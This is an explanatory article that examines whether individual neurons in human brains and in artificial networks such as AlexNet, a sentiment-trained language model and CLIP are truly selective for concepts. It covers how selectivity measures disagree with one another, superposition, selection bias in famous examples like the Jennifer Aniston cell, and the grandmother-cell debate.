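# Are single neurons systematically selective for concepts, or do a few examples mislead?

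## What does it mean for a neuron to be selective for a concept?

A neuron is selective for a concept when it responds more strongly to inputs that contain the concept than to inputs that do not. Neuroscientists have found cells in the human brain that fire for one particular person or object. The most famous responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Computer scientists have found comparable neurons in artificial networks, including one in a language model that tracks the sentiment of a text. If most neurons were like these, a researcher could work out what a network represents by examining its neurons one at a time. Researchers disagree about whether such neurons are typical. Brains and networks contain a great many neurons, but people test few of them, on few concepts, and striking cases are more likely to be published.

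### Neurons, directions and concepts

An artificial neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, computes weighted sums of them using weights set by training, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron (many papers write "unit") is one entry in a layer's list, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. The corresponding quantity for a brain cell is its firing rate. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), counts 768 neurons in the output of each layer of BERT base, an early language model. Image networks apply the same filter at every position in the picture, and researchers usually treat all the copies of one filter,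 called a channel, as a single neuron.

The activations of a layer with *d* neurons are the coordinates of a point in a *d*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times neuron 12 plus 0.8 times neuron 40. A single neuron is the special case with only one non-zero weight.

In some layers, there is no obvious reason to single out individual neurons over other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. You could scramble the coordinates of the embeddings with a random invertible transformation and build the reverse transformation into the next set of weights. The model would behave identically, even though its individual coordinates would mean something different. This does not work where a function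 such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Such a layer has what they call a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats neurons differently from other directions. This encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

A concept here is a property that people can name and label in inputs. For the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", Sajjad and colleagues use one set of labels to mark the suffix of "receives" and another to mark "Obama" as a person and "USA" as a place. A network may also represent things that nobody has a word for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count those as concepts too in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks. The usual tests of selectivity miss them because nobody can label a dataset for them.

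### Measuring selectivity

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 images, of which 1,000 show a dog. A neuron fires, meaning its activation exceeds a threshold the researcher has set, on 90% of the dog images and 5% of the others. It therefore fires on 900 dog images and 4,950 other images. The neuron is eighteen times as likely to fire on a dog image as on any other image, which makes it seem selective for dogs, but only about 15% of the images it fires on show a dog.

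The common measures split over this case. For simplicity, let the activation be 1 when the neuron fires and 0 when it does not.

| Measure | Definition | Dog neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Average activation on dog images minus average activation on the rest | 0.85 |
| Class selectivity index | The same difference, divided by the sum of the two averages | 0.89 |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random dog image gets a higher activation than a random other image, counting ties as half; 0.5 is guessing | 0.93 |
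| Recall | Share of dog images on which the neuron fires | 0.90 |
| Precision | Share of firings that are on dog images | 0.15 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | Images with both a dog and a firing, divided by images with either | 0.15 |

Researchers often compute IoU on regions within images, as the surveying method Network Dissection does. They measure how much the area where a channel is active overlaps with the area a person has outlined as, for example, "dog".

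Precision and IoU are low because dogs are rare in the dataset. If *r* is the firing rate on dogs, *f* the firing rate on other images and *p* the share of dogs in the dataset, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). On a dataset that is half dogs, the same neuron's precision rises from 15% to 95%, with *r* and *f* unchanged. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the make-up of the dataset, and a neuron with high recall or AUC can still fire mostly on images without dogs.

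Another limitation of the class selectivity index is that it gives a low score to a neuron that carries some information about many classes, as *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) acknowledges. The index, as used in that paper, compares a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average activation over all remaining classes. It runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one.

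### Disagreement on the same neurons

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* by Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examines how much this matters in a real network. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that many people credit with starting the modern era of neural network research. Using only the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, they scored more than 5,000 neurons in its last three hidden layers (the layers between input and output).

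One of those neurons looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarchs, well above the 75% that earlier researchers had required of an object detector. Its class selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, and 72 others did not activate it at all. At the threshold that best balances hits against false alarms, the neuron detects at least 82% of the Monarchs, but by Gale and colleagues' count, more than 99% of the images above that threshold are something else. The dog neuron had the same problem, but it is worse here because Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the images.

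The number of neurons in a layer that count as selective depends on the measure. Gale and colleagues analysed 2,239 neurons in AlexNet's seventh layer. On the class selectivity index, 1,487 of them scored above 0.9, but only 14 did on precision among the top 60 images. A much stricter test measures the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more than every image from every other class. The highest share for any neuron in the three layers was 8%. One could therefore defensibly report from the same activations that two thirds of the layer is selective, less than 1% of it, or none. The index probably gives so many high scores because many neurons have zero activation for most images. The butterfly neuron had zero activation for 596,734 images, which makes its average over other classes tiny and pushes the ratio towards 1 even if it responds inconsistently to its favoured class.

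The measures can even pick out different concepts. Volunteers saw dogs in synthetic images that a program had optimised to activate one channel in the fifth layer, and the photograph that activated that channel most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, though they granted that how selective a neuron must be to count as one is a matter of terminology. One moderate standard they consider requires a threshold at which the neuron has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The dog neuron meets the first condition, with 900 hits and 100 misses, but fails the second because it has 4,950 false alarms.

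*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 of these measures through two sanity checks. A neuron's score should fall when half of a concept's labels are deleted at random, and also when as many wrong labels are added as there were right ones. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve reliably passed both checks. The difference of means and the AUC failed, mainly because of rare concepts. For example, if a neuron fires on all 1,000 images of dogs and on nothing else, deleting 500 of the dog labels lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 but lowers the AUC only from 1 to 0.997, because the 500 mislabelled dogs are far outnumbered by 99,000 images of other things.

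Precision and recall also fail when used alone. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets. "Animal" gets perfect precision, since every firing is on an animal, and "dog" gets perfect recall, since the neuron fires on every dog. (They swap the terms "precision" and "recall".) Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" higher than both "animal" and "dog".

A neuron can pass a strict test of selectivity. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, took a neuron from the language model Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript and used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several programming languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Another neuron also activated on JavaScript text but scored only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random sample. The code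 it retrieved suggests that it responds to web programming more broadly. A researcher who had seen only a few JavaScript examples that activated each neuron could easily have given both the same label.

### More concepts than neurons

A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Dravid and colleagues note that monosemanticity has no agreed operational definition. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to both concepts and changing its activation also changes the network's behaviour on both. The classification also depends on how people divide up concepts. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. The cell responded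 to two concepts if each actress counts as one, but to a single concept if "the cast of *Friends*" is allowed. Likewise, the scores in the table would be the same whether the dog neuron's 4,950 other firings were all on snow, on anything with fur, or on inputs with nothing in common that anyone can describe.

One simple reason to expect polysemantic neurons is that a layer has fewer neurons than there are concepts, so not every concept can have its own neuron. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 channels, but the network sorts images into 1,000 classes. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that language models handle more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Concepts more abstract than words add to that number.

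Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and two neurons. Red is the point (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are evenly spaced around a circle. The first neuron is positive for red and negative for the other two; the second is zero for red, positive for green and negative for blue. Neither neuron is dedicated to one colour, but together they identify all three. The overlap also causes interference. For example, a dark red at a third of full strength lands on the same point as a salmon pink mixed from full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The code is unambiguous only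 if at most two colours are present at a time.

Features therefore need to be sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks represented the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Large layers can fit far more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

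The counting argument rules out a private neuron for every concept, but it does not limit the share of neurons that are selective. A layer of 256 channels could give 256 of 1,000 classes a channel each and lose the other 744. That would make a poor classifier, but it is arithmetically possible. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove that a layer has too few neurons. If a layer has two neurons and represents just two concepts, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

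### Two claims in one question

"Neurons are selective for concepts" can mean that a large share of the neurons in a layer pass some test of selectivity. It can also mean that neurons pass the test more often, or by a wider margin, than other directions in the same layer. People tend to argue for both claims at once, but either can be true without the other.

Selective neurons can be common in a layer even when single neurons are no more selective than other directions in its activation space. If the signal for "dog" runs along the diagonal between two neurons, both neurons' activations rise when a dog appears, but so does the activation along every other direction within 90 degrees of the diagonal. Many neurons may also be selective without any learning. In the simulations of *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019), about a third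 of the cells in a typical network showed statistically significant selectivity, with a range from 14% to 82% across 14 networks. The selectivity was weak, with an AUC on average only 0.04 away from the chance level of 0.5. Counting the significant cells would still have turned up many, but a random mixture of the same cells would presumably have carried some of the signal too.

In the opposite case, few neurons are selective, but neurons are still more likely to be selective than random directions are. If one neuron in a hundred passes a strict test and only one random direction in ten thousand does, neurons are a much better place to look, even though 99% of them fail. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compares the neurons of language models with random rotations of them and notes that "a privileged axis does not need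 to be monosemantic". A neuron can respond to several things and still carry more information about one of them than a random combination of neurons would.

Researchers have disputed for over a decade whether individual neurons are more interpretable than random directions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) contrasts a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, which found that they are not, with work in which individual neurons often correlate with concepts that people understand. These results do not strictly contradict each other, since such correlations can show that selective neurons are common without showing that neurons are more selective than random directions. De Varda and colleagues argue that if a layer's axes are arbitrary, studying its neurons one at a time reveals nothing that studying random directions would not, however many of the neurons look selective.

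## How were the best-known concept neurons chosen?

Most of the famous examples come from three studies. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) described the Jennifer Aniston cell. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported the sentiment neuron. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) presented neurons for Spider-Man, Donald Trump and many other subjects in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. The three teams searched for neurons in different ways, so their examples support different conclusions.

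| Study | Neurons available | Neurons examined | How the team found the ones it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | About a billion in the brain region | 993 recorded units in eight patients | Showed about 94 pictures per session, then retested the people and things that had drawn a response |
| Radford and colleagues | 4,096 | All 4,096, for one concept | Trained a classifier that favours using few neurons |
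| Goh and colleagues | 2,560 in the layer they studied most | All open to browsing; 50 classified in a sample | Looked through the images and words that activate each neuron |

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The eight patients had drug-resistant epilepsy, and doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. Doctors placed them on clinical grounds alone, so the researchers had no say in which cells they recorded, but they did choose what to show the patients. In earlier recordings, they had noticed one cell that responded to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton and another that responded to the Beatles, and they designed the 2005 experiment to find more cells like these.

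Each experiment began with a screening session, in which the patient saw pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some the team had picked after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The team then worked out which pictures had made at least one cell respond. In a testing session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing that had drawn a response. If there were too few of these, they added the pictures with the strongest responses. On average, a testing session included 89 pictures and showed 14 people or things in several views.

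The researchers recorded from 993 units, each either a single cell or a group of cells whose signals they could not separate. They counted a unit as responsive if at least one picture made it fire at least twice and more than five standard deviations above its baseline. Of the 993 units, 132 were responsive, and on average these responded to fewer than 3% of the pictures.

The researchers next checked whether each responsive unit also fired for other pictures of the same person or thing. For each unit, they computed the AUC for telling pictures of that person or thing from all the other pictures, then repeated the calculation for 99 equally large random sets of pictures. A unit counted as invariant if its AUC was higher for the real set than for all 99 random ones, which would happen about 1% of the time for a unit with no preference. Fifty-one units passed, far more than expected by chance.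 Eight of the responsive units also responded to a person's written name.

The Aniston cell, the extreme case, fired about five times for a picture of her, was nearly silent for most others, and had an AUC of 1.00. That score depends on how the researchers defined the concept. The cell did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, and they counted those among the other pictures, so the perfect score is for Aniston alone. Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, and the researchers treated the two buildings as one landmark. Both decisions are reasonable, but they raised the units' scores.

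If you show a cell 94 pictures and report its strongest response, part of that response will be luck. The published results come from fresh presentations in the second session, so a lucky response during screening could not inflate them. The study is strong evidence that some cells in this region respond to very different pictures of the same person.

These recordings are much weaker evidence about how common such cells are. The 51 invariant units make up 5% of those recorded, but the procedure biases that figure both upward and downward. The testing sessions concentrated on pictures that had already produced responses, which raised the figure, and the choice of familiar subjects probably raised it too. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, explain that these cells respond most often to pictures of the patient's family, the patient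 and the experimenters, less often to celebrities, and least often to strangers. On the other hand, a cell that responds only to someone outside the picture set counts as unresponsive, and cells that rarely fire are easy to miss. Rey and colleagues put the number of neurons in the region at about a billion, so the recordings sampled roughly one in a million.

The study also did not show that the Aniston cell responds only to Aniston. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against inferring one cell per concept. They could test only a tiny portion of the possible pictures in half an hour, so finding one that activated a cell that quickly suggested that each cell responds to several things. Later estimates range from 50 to 150 per cell.

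### The sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network reads a text one character at a time and keeps a running summary of it in 4,096 neurons. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell positive texts from negative ones using the values of these neurons at the end of each text. They trained it with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the classifier's weights and drives the weights of unhelpful neurons to exactly zero. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units". Among these, the researchers found a single neuron that was highly predictive of sentiment.

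A threshold on this neuron alone correctly classified 92.30% of the test reviews from the film website IMDB, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues concluded that the neuron contained almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Fixing its value at 1 made the network generate positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it generate negative ones, though some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences.

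This search covered every neuron in the layer, but only one concept. The concept was also a favourable one, because the researchers had picked training text to suit sentiment analysis, and whether a review is positive or negative probably helps a great deal in predicting its next character. The result shows that a network can develop a neuron that tracks an abstract property without being trained on labels for it, but not what the other 4,095 neurons respond to or how many other concepts have a neuron.

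Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the same network and trained classifiers with and without the famous neuron. They used four datasets: short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and Rotten Tomatoes, Amazon customer reviews, and full-length IMDB reviews.

| Neurons the classifier could use | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
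|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

The original paper reported the neuron's accuracy on IMDB, the dataset where it comes closest to matching the full set of neurons. The neuron alone makes 11% more errors than the full set on IMDB, and between 24% and 39% more on the three sets of shorter texts.

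The last row is harder to square with the original conclusion. Without the sentiment neuron, the classifier loses less than one percentage point on three datasets and gains slightly on the fourth. The other neurons must therefore hold nearly all the information that the famous one holds. (Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs, not from the network, so this does not tell us whether the network itself could do without it.)

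They also trained a separate classifier on each neuron. Some neurons rivalled the sentiment neuron, and many were poor predictors. They then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these sets beat the sentiment neuron on SST. This refutes the idea that almost all the information is in one neuron, though it doesn't show that the sentiment neuron is ordinary. The comparison is also a little unfair, since a classifier with 100 neurons has 100 weights to fit.

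The L1 penalty helps explain why the original search turned up just one neuron. When several neurons carry much the same information, a classifier trained with this penalty usually puts its weight on the strongest and sets the others to zero. A sparse classifier is therefore useful for finding one neuron that works, but the number of neurons it selects is a poor estimate of how many do.

Even the label "sentiment" slightly overstates what the neuron tracks. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test text, the accuracy of the classifier on all 4,096 neurons fell from 92% to 52%, because the neurons' final values depend heavily on the last words the network has read. Radford and colleagues had already described the neuron as tracking local sentiment as the text goes along. Work on later models has moved from neurons to directions. *Language Models Linearly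 Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of large language models.

### The neurons of CLIP

Goh and colleagues focused on the 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in a mid-sized version of CLIP. Two members of the team made the first find, the Spider-Man neuron, while browsing the images that activated each neuron most. It responds to the character in costume, drawings of him, spiders and a picture of the word "spider". The team then built a search tool that made such neurons easy to find. They also generated synthetic images to activate particular neurons and showed the model pictures of English words to see which neurons responded.

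From all this they assembled a gallery of neurons from four versions of CLIP and sorted them by hand into families, such as people, regions, emotions, holidays and brands. The gallery shows how abstract a neuron's selectivity can be, but not how common such neurons are. A layer of 2,560 neurons could supply 100 striking examples even if only 4% of its neurons were striking.

The article's most informative result on this question is therefore in a footnote. The team checked a sample of 50 neurons from the layer and judged 38 (76%) interpretable. Another 9 (18%) were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, meaning that each of the separate things they responded to made sense. The team could not yet interpret the remaining 3 (6%).

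The article gives a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the share of interpretable neurons, which follows from the standard formula for a random sample. If a share *p* of *n* sampled neurons is interpretable, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50), or about 0.06. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, giving 0.76 ± 0.12. For the whole layer, that is between about 1,640 and 2,250 interpretable neurons. Even the lower figure is a majority of the layer, which hand-picked examples could not have established.

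However, the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for errors of judgement. A label that fits a neuron's top images may not fit the rest, as happened with AlexNet's butterfly neuron. The team checked a few neurons much more closely. For the Trump neuron, they hand-labelled about 650 images from across its range of activations. More than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly (above 30 standard deviations) were related to Trump. At lower activations, it also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. As the team pointed out, this analysis measures a neuron's precision but not its recall.

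The sample of 50 also had no comparison group. Goh and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, individual neurons are more interpretable than random directions, but they gave no corresponding figure for random directions. The 76% could therefore mostly reflect how easily people find a theme in a set of images.

Even if a high share of neurons are interpretable, most concepts may still have no neuron of their own. Goh and colleagues note that this is true of the vast majority of people CLIP recognises. The model represents them with combinations of neurons, and the Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Pence. Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every version of CLIP. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San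 Francisco neuron despite their best efforts. It is therefore usually possible to find a concept for a given neuron, even though most people CLIP recognises have no neuron to find.

The team did search the whole layer for one family, the regional neurons. They looked at the five English words that activated each neuron most and found 64 neurons, or 2.5%, for which all five were geographical. This count misses neurons that respond to words with a looser regional connection, such as "hockey" for Canada. Allowing for those, they estimated that about 4% of the neurons were regional, or up to 8% on a more liberal definition.

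### Ten neurons picked for being selective

*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis by Bocini (2025), examined whether some neurons in the same layer of CLIP are more interpretable than others. Bocini studied ten of the layer's 2,560 neurons, including the Trump neuron and neurons for fire, sailboats, mushrooms and Arabic script. Bocini took some of the ten from earlier research and found the others with a statistical pre-screening that compared each neuron's responses to images of a concept with its responses to control images.

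The thesis bases its selectivity score on Cohen's *d*, the difference between a neuron's average activation on images of the concept and on other images, divided by the standard deviation within the two groups. Apart from a small-sample correction, the score is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both groups of activations are normally distributed with equal spread, Φ(*d*/√2) equals the AUC.

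Nine of the ten neurons scored 1.000 and the tenth, for raised hands, scored 0.999. The standard deviation across the ten was about 0.00023. When Bocini repeated the analysis with a different random seed, a neuron's score changed by 0.0010 on average, about four times that standard deviation, so ranking these neurons by selectivity would only reflect noise.

Yet the neurons differed in other ways. Bocini showed 110 people images, some of them synthetic, that strongly activated each neuron, and asked them to type what they saw. They recognised the concept in 87% of the images for the fire neuron but in only 20% of those for the puppy neuron, although both neurons had a selectivity of 1.000. Bocini also set each neuron's activation to zero or doubled it, and scored how much this changed CLIP's final representation of an image. The scores ranged from 0.08 for the mushroom neuron to 0.31 for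 a neuron that responds to fashion models.

Selectivity failed to separate the neurons partly because its formula squeezes high values together near 1. The Trump neuron has a *d* of 8.36, which gives a score within two billionths of 1. A neuron with a *d* of 5 separates its concept much less well but still scores 0.9998. Ranking the neurons by *d* would have preserved more of the difference.

The rest of the problem comes from choosing neurons by the same quantity that is then measured, and no change to the formula removes it. Suppose the scores of all 2,560 neurons were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The ten highest would typically all be above 0.998, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.0006. Someone who saw only those ten would learn that they score highly, which is why they were picked, and almost nothing about the other 2,550. If half the neurons in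 the layer had no selectivity at all, the top ten would look almost the same.

Selection also hides how selectivity relates to other properties. Among Bocini's ten neurons, the correlation between selectivity and human recognition was −0.014, but these neurons differ too little in selectivity to show whether the two are related across the layer. Bocini found that an average of selectivity, causal effect and robustness to image distortions predicted human recognition better than selectivity alone. But with only ten neurons, its rank correlation of 0.33 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35).

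Scores are also inflated if researchers choose and score neurons on the same images. Every measured score is partly luck, and the neurons with the highest scores tend to be those that had good luck, so their scores drop on new images. Fresh data, such as the second session with the epilepsy patients and the IMDB test reviews, solve this problem but do not make the chosen neurons typical. The 51 invariant brain units had a median AUC of 0.94 in the testing sessions, but that median leaves out the 81 responsive units that failed the test for invariance, which required a unit's AUC to beat those of 99 random sets of pictures. To find out how selective a typical neuron is, researchers have to draw neurons without looking at their scores first, as Goh and colleagues did with their 50.

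## What can a test with few concepts tell us about the rest?

Researchers sample concepts as well as neurons, so choosing neurons at random solves only part of the sampling problem. The epilepsy patients saw about 100 pictures, while an adult can recognise tens of thousands of people and things. A neuron that responded to one picture might also have responded to many others that the patients never saw.

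Suppose a neuron responds to a fraction *a* of all the concepts a person knows, and researchers test *S* of them, picked at random. The neuron responds to a given tested concept with probability *a*, and to none of the other *S* − 1 with probability (1 − *a*)^(*S* − 1). Any of the *S* concepts could be the one it responds to, so the probability that it responds to exactly one is *S* × *a* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − 1).

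If a neuron responds to *a* = 0.5% of concepts and a test includes *S* = 100 concepts, the neuron has a 30% chance of responding to exactly one of them and a 0.995^100, or 61%, chance of responding to none. So 39% of such neurons respond to at least one tested concept, and 77% of those respond to exactly one. A neuron in that 77% would seem selective for a single person or object, but it would respond to about 50 concepts out of 10,000.

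| Share of concepts a neuron responds to | Concepts out of 10,000 | Neurons that respond to at least one of 100 | Of those, neurons that respond to exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 39% | 77% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 58% |
| 3% | 300 | 95% | 15% |

A test with 100 pictures will usually identify a neuron that responds to several percent of all concepts, but it is poor at telling more selective neurons apart. It also can't measure a rate below 1% for any neuron that responds to at least one picture. Rey and colleagues report that units in this brain region respond to an average of 1–3% of the pictures shown. If that average covers only responsive units, as it seems to, the number of pictures may account for much of it. Neurons with a true rate of 0.5% would average 1.3% in a 100-picture test if only those that responded at least once were counted.

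A neuron that responds to only one of 100 pictures may still respond to many untested concepts. Its lack of response to the other 99 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a response rate of almost 3%, or about 300 concepts in 10,000. If the neuron responded to only one other concept among 10,000, researchers would have to show about 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. At about 100 pictures per half hour, that would take two days without a break.

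### Fifty to 150 objects per cell

One neuron's record reveals little, but the pattern across many neurons recorded at once narrows the possibilities. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, applied this idea to 1,425 units from 34 recording sessions with 11 patients. As in the Aniston study, a response had to be more than five standard deviations above baseline. They began by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For each session, they then used Bayes' rule to calculate how plausible each value was, given how many pictures drew a response from at least one unit.

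The estimate of *a* averaged 0.54% across the sessions. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. If the region has a billion neurons, a typical picture activates about five million of them.

The estimate of 0.54% depends on the threshold, and rises to 1.2% at three standard deviations. It also assumes that every recorded cell helps to represent objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, in case those cells have another role, the estimate rose to 0.9%. They still considered 0.54% more likely to be too high than too low, because electrodes miss cells that never fire during a session and because patients saw mostly familiar things, which evoke more responses.

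The model also assumes that all the cells share the same *a*, and the data fit this assumption less well. For a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, a shared rate of 0.54% predicts that 15.9 units will respond to 17.9 different pictures. The actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. Since about half the predicted number of units responded to almost the predicted number of pictures, those units were less selective than the model implies, and the others responded less. Waydo and colleagues thought the overall agreement was very good, given how much the sessions varied.

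Two physicists, Magyar and Collins (2014), examined this discrepancy in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*. They used a later set of recordings that lists how many units responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on, out of an average of 97 pictures. They compared a model in which all neurons share one response rate with a model with two groups of neurons. The table gives the counts for the hippocampus, with the approximate numbers that their fitted rates imply.

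| Pictures a unit responded to | Units observed | Expected with one shared rate | Expected with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| Two | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| Three or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

In the two-group model, 6% of hippocampal neurons each respond to 2.6% of concepts, and the other 94% each respond to only 0.1%. If a person knows 10,000 concepts, a neuron in the small group responds to about 260 of them and a neuron in the large group to about 10. The average across all the neurons is 0.25%, which is typical of neither group. The small group produces about 60% of all responses, so researchers who study whichever cells respond get a sample that Magyar and Collins call "extremely biased".

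About seven in eight of the cells that respond to exactly one picture in a test should belong to the quiet group. The typical one-picture cell may therefore be more selective than Waydo and colleagues' average, though it would still respond to several things.

The two groups are an approximation, since the data cannot separate neurons with similar rates. The model fits the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex well, the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex badly. The formula also assumes that the pictures are a fair sample of what the patient knows, and a fair sample matters more if a neuron's preferred concepts resemble one another. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports that cells in this region respond to a particular part of a space of visual features. If so, a picture set full of actors could make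 some cells look unselective and miss others.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that represents one specific, complex thing, such as your grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, in which a surgeon removes all the brain cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to grandmother cells. The Aniston cell revived the idea. Quian Quiroga and three co-authors rejected it in 2008, arguing that the cell's brain region uses a sparse code, in which only a small share of neurons responds to each thing but each neuron responds to many things.

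The Aniston study makes it very unlikely that each concept has a single neuron, because it sampled only about one neuron in a million and would almost certainly have missed a lone Aniston neuron. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* also argues against a milder version, in which each concept has many neurons but each neuron has only one concept, because "the hit rate for finding such cells seems too high". If each neuron had one concept out of 10,000, 100 pictures should activate about 1% of neurons. In Magyar and Collins's hippocampal data, 175 of 1,194 units responded, or 15%. Familiar things may well have more than their share of neurons, but they would need about fifteen times their share to explain the gap. Also, 62 of the 175 units responded to more than one picture, though some of these units combined the signals of several cells.

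Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, object more generally that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. They discuss a study that recorded 850 neurons in monkeys and found one that responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. If the other 849 neurons are for faces the monkeys did not see, as a defender of grandmother cells can argue, then the apparently selective neuron might also respond to some of those unseen faces.

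*The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, defends the view that some neurons each represent a single familiar category. Bowers, who describes himself as one of the few who take grandmother cells seriously, thinks critics attack a theory nobody holds. In the theory he defends, such a neuron responds most strongly to its own category and more weakly to similar ones, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. Models of word recognition work this way. Plaut and McClelland describe one in which the input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" but also partly activates the unit for "blue". If every word that activated a unit counted as something it represented, the "blue" unit would seem to represent several words.

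The emphasis on familiarity also affects which experiments count as evidence. In 2017, Chang and Tsao reported that neurons in the monkey visual system respond to individual dimensions of a 50-dimensional space of faces, and that about 200 of these neurons together encode a face. They took this as evidence against neurons for individual faces. Bowers objects that the monkeys saw unfamiliar human faces, for which no version of the theory predicts a dedicated neuron. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same objection in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

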